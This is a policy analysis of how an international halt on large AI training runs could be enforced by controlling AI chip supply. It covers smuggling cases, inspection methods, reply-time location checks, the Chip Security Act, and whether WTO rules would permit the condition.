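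The Bureau of Industry and Security has few people to check what applicants tell it. In the 2025 financial year, it had about 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million to administer export controls on every kind of dual-use product. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, still less than half the value of the servers that allegedly went to China during those few weeks of 2025. CNAS found that a single export control officer covered South-East Asia and Australia. CSIS recommends stationing more officers in the main transit hubs, sharing data with local customs agencies and using software to trace suspicious sales.

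Malaysia has required export permits for high-performance American AI chips since July 2025, and exporters must give at least 30 days' notice, Fortune reported. The notice gives officials time to visit the warehouse, but only if the exporter declares the chips.

Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors charge dealers with fraud for lying to suppliers. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Prosecutors may have no case against a dealer who never lied, even if the chips went to China.

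### How large a leak a halt could bear

Today's export controls can work despite some smuggling because their purpose is to keep China behind, whereas a halt has to keep every non-member and every cheating member below a fixed limit. The table assumes that chips run at 40% of an H100's peak speed, the slower assumption from earlier sections, and that an eight-chip server costs $280,000 before any smuggler's mark-up.

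| Smuggled H100s in one cluster | Price | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3.5 million | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | $35 million | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | $350 million | 3 days | 290 days |
| 140,000 | $4.9 billion | 5 hours | 21 days |

Ten thousand smuggled H100s could therefore complete a training run a hundred times the drafts' limit in less than a year. Ten thousand is only slightly more than the number in the Lui case, if the price estimate is right, and it is less than 0.2% of the 6.9 million B300-equivalents that American companies are expected to make this year.

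Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence services could probably find a cluster of that size but might miss one of 1,000 chips, which could exceed the training limit in a month. Such a cluster needs only about 125 servers, so member states should treat the loss of even a hundred servers to a single buyer as an emergency. The halt could probably withstand the loss of a few hundred chips a year to scattered buyers who used them to run existing models.

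Smuggled chips also accumulate. If 2,000 went missing each year and one government collected them all, it would have 10,000 after five years, minus any that had broken. Inspectors should therefore assess the total number of chips missing since the agreement began, even if each year's losses look small.

Past smuggling rates are only a rough guide to smuggling under a halt. Members would record every new chip's serial number and destination, which nobody does now, so the records would show when a server went missing. If China joined, Chinese buyers, the largest group of customers for smuggled chips, could buy them legally. But any state left outside would pay very high prices, and a government running a secret training programme might pay almost any price.

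### What an inspector can look for

The recent cases suggest what to check:

| Warning sign | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases out of proportion to the buyer | Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024 | Loans, investors and customer contracts |
| New owners with little visible business | Megaspeed's parent company dates from October 2023 and lists the same two officers | Company registers and the officers' other firms |
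| Payment from a third party | Shipping companies allegedly paid Lui's firm | Bank records, and who hired the payer |
| The seller's staff arranging the buyer's paperwork | Super Micro employees allegedly directed the purchase orders | Messages between the two companies |
| Servers still in boxes long after delivery | The dummy servers in rented warehouses | Whether machines chosen at random start up and report the right serial numbers |
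| Loose, damaged or replaced labels | Stickers moved with a hair dryer | Labels against the number stored in the chip |
| Too little electricity for the declared chips | None of these cases, but 1,000 chips draw about a megawatt at full load | Power bills, cooling equipment and site visits |

AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) describes the company's accounts and ownership. Thairath, citing Bloomberg, reported that Megaspeed had imported Nvidia equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand without explaining who had paid. This justifies an inspection but is not proof of smuggling, because cloud companies often grow fast on borrowed money.

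Counting servers is a weak check, as the dummy servers showed. Inspectors should arrive at short notice, choose the machines themselves and make them run a calculation that a fake could not finish. Inspectors could use automatic location checks built into the chips to decide which sites to visit first.

### What membership would change for transit states

Malaysia and Singapore currently gain little by stopping diversion. They would be using police time to enforce another country's policy and risking their trade with China, while freight companies, warehouses and data centres profit from diversion. The November rule also imposes the same licence requirement on a country whether it investigates smugglers energetically or ignores them.

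If the five countries joined a halt regime, they would have agreed to the rule themselves, which would answer Singapore's objection to enforcing unilateral controls. Shipping chips to a non-member would become an offence even if the dealer had not lied. Membership would also bring a presumption of approval for chip sales, which Malaysia needs for its data-centre industry to keep growing. Washington could offer to lift the November licence requirement from any of the five that joined and passed its first inspections. The regime should also oblige members to answer one another's requests for sales and customs records within a set time, since the Singaporean police could not trace the Megaspeed servers without such records.

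Holding a state responsible for missing chips could backfire, however. If Malaysia lost its supply whenever a warehouse was robbed, its officials would have a reason to hide the theft. The regime should therefore be lenient about losses that a state reports within a few days, and suspend supply only for concealment or repeated failure. Richer members could help pay for customs officers and inspectors in transit states, since their work would protect everyone.

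If transit states stayed outside the agreement, suppliers would stop sending them chips, which would close the current smuggling routes. Smugglers would then have to obtain chips within member states. Some already have experience doing this, since Lui's company was in California and Hsu's was in Texas. Members, including the United States, would need to track domestic resales as closely as exports.

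## Checking where chips are after they are sold

The Bureau of Industry and Security can look up how many AI chips American companies have shipped to a foreign customer, but not how many that customer still has. A supply condition would need a list of where every chip is now and a way for inspectors to check that the list is accurate.

### Registers, paper trails and audits

Checking starts with the register of chips that both halt drafts and Belfield's plan require. Inspectors who count 900 chips in a building can't tell that 100 are missing unless they know there should be 1,000. But a register contains only what owners report. Current American rules require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centres with a special trusted status, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

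Chain-of-custody records show how a chip reached its owner. An auditor picks a chip and follows it through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs from the factory to the data centre. The trail can be long because Nvidia sells partly through server makers and a few big distributors, which supply many small resellers. Dealers can also forge papers, so Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as weak on its own.

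Physical audits are much stronger, and inspectors need not see every chip. If they pick serial numbers from the register at random, a short formula gives their chance of picking at least one missing chip:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

Suppose a company has declared 20,000 chips and secretly sold 1,000 of them, or 5%. A random check of 60 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one that the company cannot produce. But if inspectors sampled a world register of 10 million chips, the 1,000 missing chips would be 0.01% of the total, and inspectors would need to check about 30,000 for the same chance of finding one. Random audits therefore work best once inspectors have some idea whom to audit.

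Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing owners without a visit, by ordering them to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had sold the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s, about 0.45% a year needed replacing. A halt regime would need its own offices to receive the chips, because few Chinese companies would send theirs to an American embassy.

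Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are less keen on having owners post chips to inspectors. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's study of chip tracking, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and reply-time checks are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. One risk is that an owner could move a serial number from one chip to another. Inspectors could reduce this risk by switching on each returned chip and making it prove its identity electronically.

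| Method | What inspectors learn | What it can miss | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Which chips should be where | Chips that nobody reported | Not rated |
| Chain-of-custody records | Who held each chip, and when | Forged papers and hidden resales | Low |
| Site visits | Which chips are there that day | Chips that arrive or leave between visits | High |
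| Live video | Much the same, at lower cost | Staged or AI-generated scenes | Medium |
| Random return requests | Whether an owner can produce a chip quickly | Swapped serial numbers | High |
| Reply-time checks | How far a working chip can be from a server | Chips that are off, offline or in transit | High |

### How a reply limits the distance

Advanced AI chips contain a secret key, a long number that the manufacturer stores in the chip. The chip uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends using this feature to check where chips are, because a false reply time would be harder to produce than a false GPS position. The check has five steps:

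1. A trusted server at a known place generates a new random number, called a challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
3. The chip returns the signature, and the server stops the clock.
4. The server checks the signature against the public key in the register. Because the number is new each time, nobody can have prepared the answer in advance.
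5. The server calculates how far away the chip could be.

The calculation assumes that the signals travelled at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a valid reply within 5 milliseconds, the signals travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in Shenzhen.

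A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location. A chip in Singapore with a poor connection might take 40 milliseconds to reply, and so might a chip in Shenzhen. Replies are delayed because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the calculated distance. Servers can reduce this error by repeating the challenge many times and using the fastest reply.

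Even a fast reply from a chip may not show which country the chip is in. A 750-kilometre circle around Singapore includes most of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra. If Singapore had joined the halt and Malaysia had not, inspectors would need to use servers closer to the chips or visit the sites.

### What the check assumes

The proof depends on the chip's key staying secret, because someone who extracted it could make another machine answer for the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure devices attached to AI chips, argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

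The operators must also run the servers honestly and keep them where they say they are. Nvidia runs the servers for its own location software, while CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends using a certified third party to avoid conflicts of interest. Neither arrangement would satisfy China under a halt if the operator answered to Washington. The United States and China could each run a set of servers and require every chip to respond to both.

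Network delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer, as long as the calculation uses the full speed of light. Using typical internet speeds would give smaller circles, but someone with unusually fast connections could then make a distant chip seem near. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that timing alone is vulnerable to relays, in which one machine passes messages on for another, so its method combines the distance limit with a physical fingerprint of the chip.

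The check works only when a chip is running and connected, so it cannot track chips being shipped from a factory to a warehouse. According to a Reuters report recounted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted. A halt regime could openly put sealed trackers on every large shipment and keep them there until inspectors saw the chips installed.

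### Tests, costs and Nvidia's software

Engineers have already built a basic version of the check for H100s, according to Avellar and Grunewald. In tests reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 167 servers placed an older Nvidia chip, a V100, within 270 kilometres of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. A newer B200 in a region with more servers was placed within 44 kilometres. The hosts cooperated in both cases, so the results are evidence of accuracy but little evidence of resistance to cheating.

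CSIS estimates that the firmware update (a change to the chip's built-in software) would cost under $1 million, and that 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than reply-time checks in any of them. That is a strong argument for making reply-time checks routine under today's export controls, which are meant to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. Under a halt, however, the concern would be a single government hiding a thousand chips, and that government could afford to attack the system.

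Nvidia introduced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It combines data from the server with communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the free tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

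Nvidia's location verification tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips the company had shipped by the end of 2025. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say what would happen to companies that refused. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, so it does not cover the H100 or H200. CSET estimates that reply-time checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

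That limit matters more for a halt than for export controls. American officials mainly want to know whether a chip has reached China, and 20 miles is usually precise enough for that. Inspectors in a halt regime would want to know whether a chip was still in its declared building, but an owner could move 400 chips to a warehouse across town and still pass every check. A trusted server inside each declared facility could give a much tighter limit, since a reply within 10 microseconds would put the chip within 1.5 kilometres of the server. The chip would have to sign almost instantly for this to work.

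### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026. It is one of the three chip bills that may become law as part of the annual defence bill.

The March text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them illegally. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be on-site audits, statements from companies or reply-time checks. The bill therefore does not guarantee that reply-time checks will be used on any chip. The table gives the latest dates if the bill became law on 31 December 2026.

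| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| Companies must report chips that the mechanism cannot account for, including signs of tampering | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| Officials finish assessing stronger mechanisms | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Officials may require the stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the assessment | End of 2030 |

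The 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the first two steps. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that the audits need only be "periodic", which would let owners prepare for them, and that keeping a record of every exported chip's location and user is optional.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds, announced 17 days later, makes it hard to believe that tracking is infeasible for its newest chips.

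The bill covers only chips that go abroad, which is its biggest gap as a tool for a halt. American cloud companies, the biggest owners of AI chips, could keep theirs at home without any location-checking mechanism. China would be unlikely to accept checks on its own data centres if American ones were exempt. Congress would have to extend the requirement to domestic chips and make the register compulsory.

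### Objections and replies

CSIS warns that a chip that answers messages from outside gives hackers something to attack. Supporters reply that a location check needs only a brief exchange and no access to the owner's data. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) adds that leading chips already have many of the necessary features, and that Google uses similar ones to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But CNAS says commercial designs are not meant to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip, as a cheating government would.

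Foreign buyers may distrust chips that report their location to Americans. CSIS compares the bill to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an American encryption device with built-in government access. Foreign competitors used Clipper as a selling point for their own products. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that Clipper let officials read private messages, whereas under the bill companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also argues that officials could approve more exports if they could check where the chips went.

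The campaign group is right about the difference from Clipper, but buyers may worry more about what Washington adds later, especially as Scher and colleagues want chips that inspectors can switch off remotely. Suppliers would lose fewer sales to this distrust under a halt, because every supplier state would impose the same checks. Chinese chips would be the main alternative, and only if China stayed out of the halt.

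China has already complained. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, citing claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had back doors. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip bills in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A halt regime could answer part of this complaint, because Chinese inspectors could check American chips too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more private design, in which a device contacts the server, works out its own position and reports only that it is somewhere permitted. Chinese engineers would still want to examine any such device before trusting it.

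Chips already sold are the hardest problem. Some older ones could get a firmware update, but only if their owners installed it. Buyers of smuggled chips would not, and Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Honest owners' chips could also be fitted with a secure processor and a tamper-proof case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold, so members should start recording new chips before solving the problem of old ones.

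When a chip doesn't respond to a location check, the reason is hard to determine. Some data centres have no internet connection for security reasons, and CSIS notes that the biggest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. If 1% of 10 million chips were off or offline during a check, inspectors would have to account for 100,000 chips. Owners could declare planned shutdowns in advance, and inspectors could first visit the sites with the most unresponsive chips not covered by a declaration.

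### What location cannot show

CSIS points out that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Its reply to a location check would take the same time in either case. A chip's location also doesn't show whether it is answering a hospital's questions or training a banned model. Today's export controls can still partly work without this information, but a halt cannot, because its main limit is on training. Inspectors would also need evidence of what the chips are doing.

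| Way to check use | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of cloud providers | Auditors check how much computing power each customer received | About a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
| Monitors on cables | Devices that both sides have vetted record random samples of the data passing between servers | A proposal that needs trusted devices |
| Outside sensors | Instruments measure physical signs of activity, such as power use | A proposal, meant as a backup to the cable monitors |
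| Locked servers | Sealed machines run only permitted work | A proposal that needs tamper-proof hardware |
| Limits in the chip | The chip restricts fast links to other chips, or stops when its licence runs out | Some parts exist, but they need hardening |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the two monitoring layers and the locked servers, and CNAS describes the limits built into the chip. Audits of cloud providers are the closest to being ready for use, but they measure only the amount of computing power, so they would reveal that a customer had enough for a banned run without proving that the run took place. Monitors on cables could come closer to proof, because they would pick up the heavy traffic between chips that a large training run produces. Both sides would first have to agree that the monitors neither missed traffic nor leaked trade secrets.

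Limits built into chips would reduce the need for monitors, but they would take the longest to spread. Replacing most of the existing stock of AI chips with new ones would take more than a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

A halt that began tomorrow would therefore have to rely on inspectors at declared sites. Barnett suggests that governments that did not trust the monitoring could let one another see everything their chips were running. Few armies or AI companies would welcome that. As a last resort, states could switch their chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would be the most convincing check available today, but it would also remove the main reward for joining, because hospitals, for example, could not use their chips.

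## Whether world trade law allows the condition

A government that cannot buy chips because it has not joined the halt could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's 166 members have promised not to discriminate among one another and not to restrict exports. All five supplier states belong, Taiwan as a separate customs territory, and so do China, Brazil and most other states that might stay out of the halt. North Korea and Iran do not belong, so suppliers could refuse them chips without breaking WTO rules. Applying the condition to WTO members would break those promises, and suppliers would have to justify it under one of the WTO's exceptions.

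### The rules it would break

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers trade in goods. Under Article I, a country that makes it easier to export a product to one place must make it equally easy to export the same product to every WTO member. An H100 is the same product wherever it goes, so a presumption of approval for Spain and a presumption of denial for Brazil would breach Article I. Article XI forbids bans and other limits on exports, including those imposed through export licences, but not export taxes. Article XIII requires a country that restricts exports to one member to restrict them to all.

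WTO dispute panels, usually made up of three trade experts, have enforced Article XI against governments that limited exports of raw materials. Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2022), reported a ruling against Indonesia, which had restricted nickel exports to build up its own smelters.

Renting out chips is a service, so it falls under a different agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). GATS requires equal treatment of foreign suppliers but has few rules about foreign customers. If Spain stopped Spanish cloud companies from renting to Brazilians, neither the Spanish suppliers nor the Brazilian customers could easily claim protection. Brazil would have a better case if a Brazilian-owned cloud company in Madrid could not get chips while a Canadian-owned one could. Limits on renting are therefore probably easier to defend than limits on selling, as long as they depend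 on where the customer is and not on who owns the provider.

### Protecting human life

Article XX of the GATT exempts certain measures from the agreement's other rules, including those necessary to protect human life or health. Supplier states would argue that the halt prevents a catastrophe. A panel would weigh how much the condition contributed to that aim against how much it restricted trade, and ask whether a less restrictive measure would work as well.

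Experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, but that would not defeat the argument. In 2001 the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, upheld a French ban on asbestos and said that governments may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists.

Suppliers would find it harder to show that no milder measure would work. Brazil could argue that inspectors could monitor its chips in São Paulo just as they monitor chips in Madrid. Suppliers would reply that only a government can let inspectors search for undeclared sites, which is a good argument for a thousand chips but a weak one for a few dozen.

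A measure must also not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail. The leading case on this, US–Shrimp, began when the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not make their fleets use nets with an escape hatch for sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that a country may sometimes make trade depend on another government's policies. The United States still lost, for four reasons:

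- It demanded essentially the same programme that it used at home, whatever the conditions elsewhere.
- It negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others.
- It gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt and Asian countries four months.
- It refused applications without a hearing or written reasons.

The United States then accepted any programme that protected turtles about as well as its own, and kept trying to negotiate. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme.

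The supply condition could be designed to pass the same test. Every state would need a real invitation to the negotiations and the same time to prepare. A state that stopped its large training runs and admitted inspectors without signing should get chips, just as the Montreal Protocol allows trade with non-members that comply with its limits. Inspection duties should be lighter for countries with few chips, and refusals should come with reasons and a right of appeal. The council that Scher and colleagues propose would be hard to defend, because the United States or China could keep a country out without explaining why.

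### The security exception

Article XXI is the exception governments usually cite for export controls. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action fits one of three descriptions:

1. It relates to fissionable materials, such as uranium.
2. It relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military.
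3. The member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

A separate clause covers action that a member takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security.

The first description covers controls on nuclear exports but not controls on AI chips. The second could cover controls on chips for companies that work for a foreign army, but it would not cover controls on chips for a Brazilian hospital. A condition that applied to every buyer in a non-member state would therefore have to rely mainly on the third.

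The services agreement has a nearly identical exception, so suppliers could defend limits on renting in the same way, but they would have to inform the WTO's services council.

Governments rarely tested this exception for 70 years. The American delegate who presented the text in 1947 warned that a looser version would "permit anything under the sun". *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) describes a 1949 dispute in which Czechoslovakia complained about the licences that Washington required for exports to the Soviet bloc. The other governments rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. This is the closest precedent for refusing technology to a rival, but the vote was political and set out no legal test.

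### How panels have read it

The first ruling came in April 2019. Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and argued that a panel had no power to question a security measure. The United States supported it on this point. The panel disagreed. It held that each country judges for itself what is necessary, but that a panel decides whether an emergency exists. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reproduce long extracts from this ruling and from a 2020 ruling on Saudi Arabia, which turned the reasoning into four steps:

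1. Is there a war or other emergency in international relations?
2. Did the country act while it lasted?
3. Has the country explained its security interest well enough for the panel to see a link to the measure?
4. Is the measure so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly think it necessary?

The 2019 panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not count unless they raise military or public-order concerns. Russia's situation easily met the definition, since the UN General Assembly had recognised it as involving armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions. The further a situation is from war, the more precisely a government has to explain the interest it is protecting.

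Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar in 2017 and accused it of supporting terrorism. In the Saudi case, the panel accepted that this was an emergency. It also accepted measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, since these were part of a policy of ending contact with Qataris. But it did not excuse Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate service that was stealing the broadcaster's programmes, because prosecuting it would not have required contact with any Qatari.

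Two panels ruled against the United States in December 2022. One dealt with tariffs on steel and aluminium, which Washington had defended by citing a global surplus of metal-making capacity. The other dealt with a rule that Hong Kong goods be labelled "China", a response to Beijing's crackdown there. In the Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* (2023), the law professor Tania Voon explains that both panels found international tension but did not consider it grave enough to be an emergency.

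| Case | Did the security defence succeed? | What happened to the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, transit of Ukrainian goods (2019) | Yes | WTO members adopted it, and neither side appealed |
| Saudi Arabia, intellectual property (2020) | For the limits on lawyers, but not for the failure to prosecute | Saudi Arabia appealed, then the two countries settled in 2022 |
| United States, steel and aluminium tariffs (2022) | No | The United States appealed to a body with no judges |
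| United States, labels on Hong Kong goods (2022) | No | The same |

Only the Russian ruling has formal legal status. Panels do not have to follow earlier rulings, but the Saudi panel used the Russian one as its framework. Most governments that commented on the test supported it, though the United States still rejects it.

### A rival and a friendly country

If China stayed outside the halt and kept training larger models, suppliers could cite the military tension over Taiwan and the danger of a rival building superintelligence. Refusing chips would clearly be linked to both, so the third and fourth steps would be easy.

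Whether an emergency exists would be more open to dispute. The United States and China trade heavily and keep full diplomatic relations, and a Chinese lawyer would ask how selling a chip could be an emergency when Washington was willing to take a share of the proceeds from H200 sales. However, the 2019 panel did not treat continued trade across the Russian border as a bar to the defence, and "latent armed conflict" is a fair description of the situation in the Taiwan Strait. The defence would probably succeed, and suppliers would strengthen it by ending commercial exceptions before the condition took effect.

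Denying chips to a friendly non-member would be much harder to justify. Suppliers could not claim an emergency between the United States and Brazil, so they would have to argue that the race to build superintelligence is an emergency for every state. The 2019 definition might be broad enough to cover this, but no panel has accepted an emergency based on a technology. In the Russian case, the panel relied partly on what other governments had said and done, so a General Assembly resolution calling the race an emergency would help. The treaty should also call the race an emergency and explain why chips in any non-member state add to the danger.

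The timing rule could cause trouble later. If a halt worked for ten years, tension might fall enough to end the emergency, and a non-member could then argue that the condition was no longer justified.

The fourth step also favours a narrow condition. Refusing to supply a large cluster in Brazil has a plausible link to the halt, because nobody could inspect the cluster. Refusing inspected chips to a Brazilian bank's branch in Spain has no such link, and a panel might treat that refusal like Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates. The proposed limits on phone and laptop processors for non-members have the same weakness.

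Friendly governments do bring such cases. When Japan tightened its licensing of chipmaking materials for South Korea in 2019, South Korea asked the WTO for a panel, as antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries* records. South Korea dropped the case in 2023 when Japan restored the old terms, so no panel decided whether Japan's security reasons justified the tighter licensing.

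### China's case against American chip controls

China has already challenged the US controls that a halt regime would build on. On 12 December 2022, two months after the October 2022 controls, it requested consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute. The case, DS615, covers chips, supercomputer parts, chipmaking equipment, and related services and technology, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reports that China accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far.

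Taiwan asked to join the talks in January 2023, citing its 26% share of the world's semiconductor revenue. In its reply, USTR repeated the American position that the WTO cannot review national security issues.

China's case against the US chip controls appears not to have gone beyond consultations, and no panel has ruled on it. China may have little to gain from a ruling that Washington would ignore, and if it lost, the ruling would confirm that the controls are legal. If China joined a halt and regained access to chips, it could easily withdraw the complaint as a concession. If it stayed out, it could add the supply condition to the case.

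### Safer legal routes

States in a halt regime could ask the WTO for a waiver, as participants in the Kimberley Process did. Governments set up that process in 2003 to stop rebel armies from financing themselves with rough diamonds. Participants certify where their diamonds come from and trade them only with other participants, much as a halt regime would supply chips only to its members. Some WTO members worried that this broke the rules, so in May 2003 the WTO granted a waiver from Articles I, XI and XIII of the GATT, the three that a halt regime would breach. Members have renewed it several times. The waiver does not say that the diamond rules were illegal, so asking for one would not have to weaken a later legal defence of the chip condition.

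A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of the members (125 of 166), but members nearly always decide by consensus, so a single objector can block it. A waiver must also have an end date. The Kimberley waiver was easy to grant because most diamond traders had already joined the scheme, which required them only to control diamonds.

The WTO is poorly placed to grant another waiver. Its ministerial conference in March 2026 ended without agreement on reform (World Economic Forum, *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026), and a General Council meeting later that year took no decisions (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). A waiver for a halt might pass if the United States and China both supported it and most states had already joined, but that would be too late to protect the regime at the start.

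If the UN Security Council required all states to withhold AI chips from governments that refused inspection, suppliers would not need to prove an emergency. Article XXI of the GATT protects action under UN Charter obligations, and Article 41 of the Charter lets the Council order a "complete or partial interruption of economic relations". The Charter also prevails over other treaties, including trade agreements. The Council issued a general order of this kind in 2004, when resolution 1540 required every state to control exports that could help terrorists get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

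The Security Council resolution would have to order states to refuse sales to non-members, because a text that only welcomed the halt would create no obligation. It would need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. This route could not be used against a permanent member that stayed out of the halt, but it is the best one for friendly non-members once the permanent members agree.

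Members of the halt regime could promise not to bring WTO cases against one another over its rules. This would cover disputes that the drafts make likely, such as a complaint from a member that could not buy a lithography machine or that lost its supply for cheating. The promise should still bind a state after it withdraws, because otherwise a state could leave and then sue. The promise would not bind non-members, which have the most reason to complain.

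USTR (2025) wants the WTO to make room for agreements that benefit only the states that sign them. Existing rules allow such agreements if every WTO member consents, but the agreements cannot take away the rights of states that do not sign.

Regional trade agreements are easier to adapt. The agreement between Canada and the EU protects action that carries out any "international obligations" for peace and security and does not mention the UN Charter, so a halt treaty might qualify without the Security Council. Supplier states could add the same wording to their other trade agreements, though this would not prevent a complaint at the WTO.

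### Winning a case without an appeals court

A panel's ruling becomes binding when WTO members adopt it, which happens almost automatically unless the loser appeals. The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear an appeal, and it has had none since 2020 because the United States blocks appointments. On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed filling the seats for the 102nd time and the United States refused again, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A loser can therefore keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. By the end of 2022, 25 appeals were pending (WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023)).

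The United States has done this in both security cases it lost. The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022) reported that, after the Hong Kong ruling, a spokesman said Washington would keep the labels and would not let the WTO decide matters of essential security. Washington would probably respond the same way to a ruling against an American supply condition.

The other supplier states have less freedom than the United States. The EU, Japan, China and Brazil all belong to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose 61 members agree to send appeals against one another to arbitrators and accept the result. If the Netherlands refused to let ASML sell to China, China could bring a case against the EU and get a final ruling. The EU and Japan have also argued in disputes that panels should review security claims, so they could not easily copy the American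 argument that they are beyond review. The allies therefore need a legally defensible condition more than the United States does.

A country can lawfully retaliate only at the end of this process. If the loser does not comply with a final ruling within a reasonable period, usually no more than 15 months, the winner can ask the WTO for permission to raise tariffs or suspend other benefits. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to the harm done, which they usually measure by lost sales. A non-member's loss would be chips it could not buy, and it is unclear how arbitrators would value that. The process is also slow. China complained about the steel tariffs in April 2018 and waited more than four years for the panel's report.

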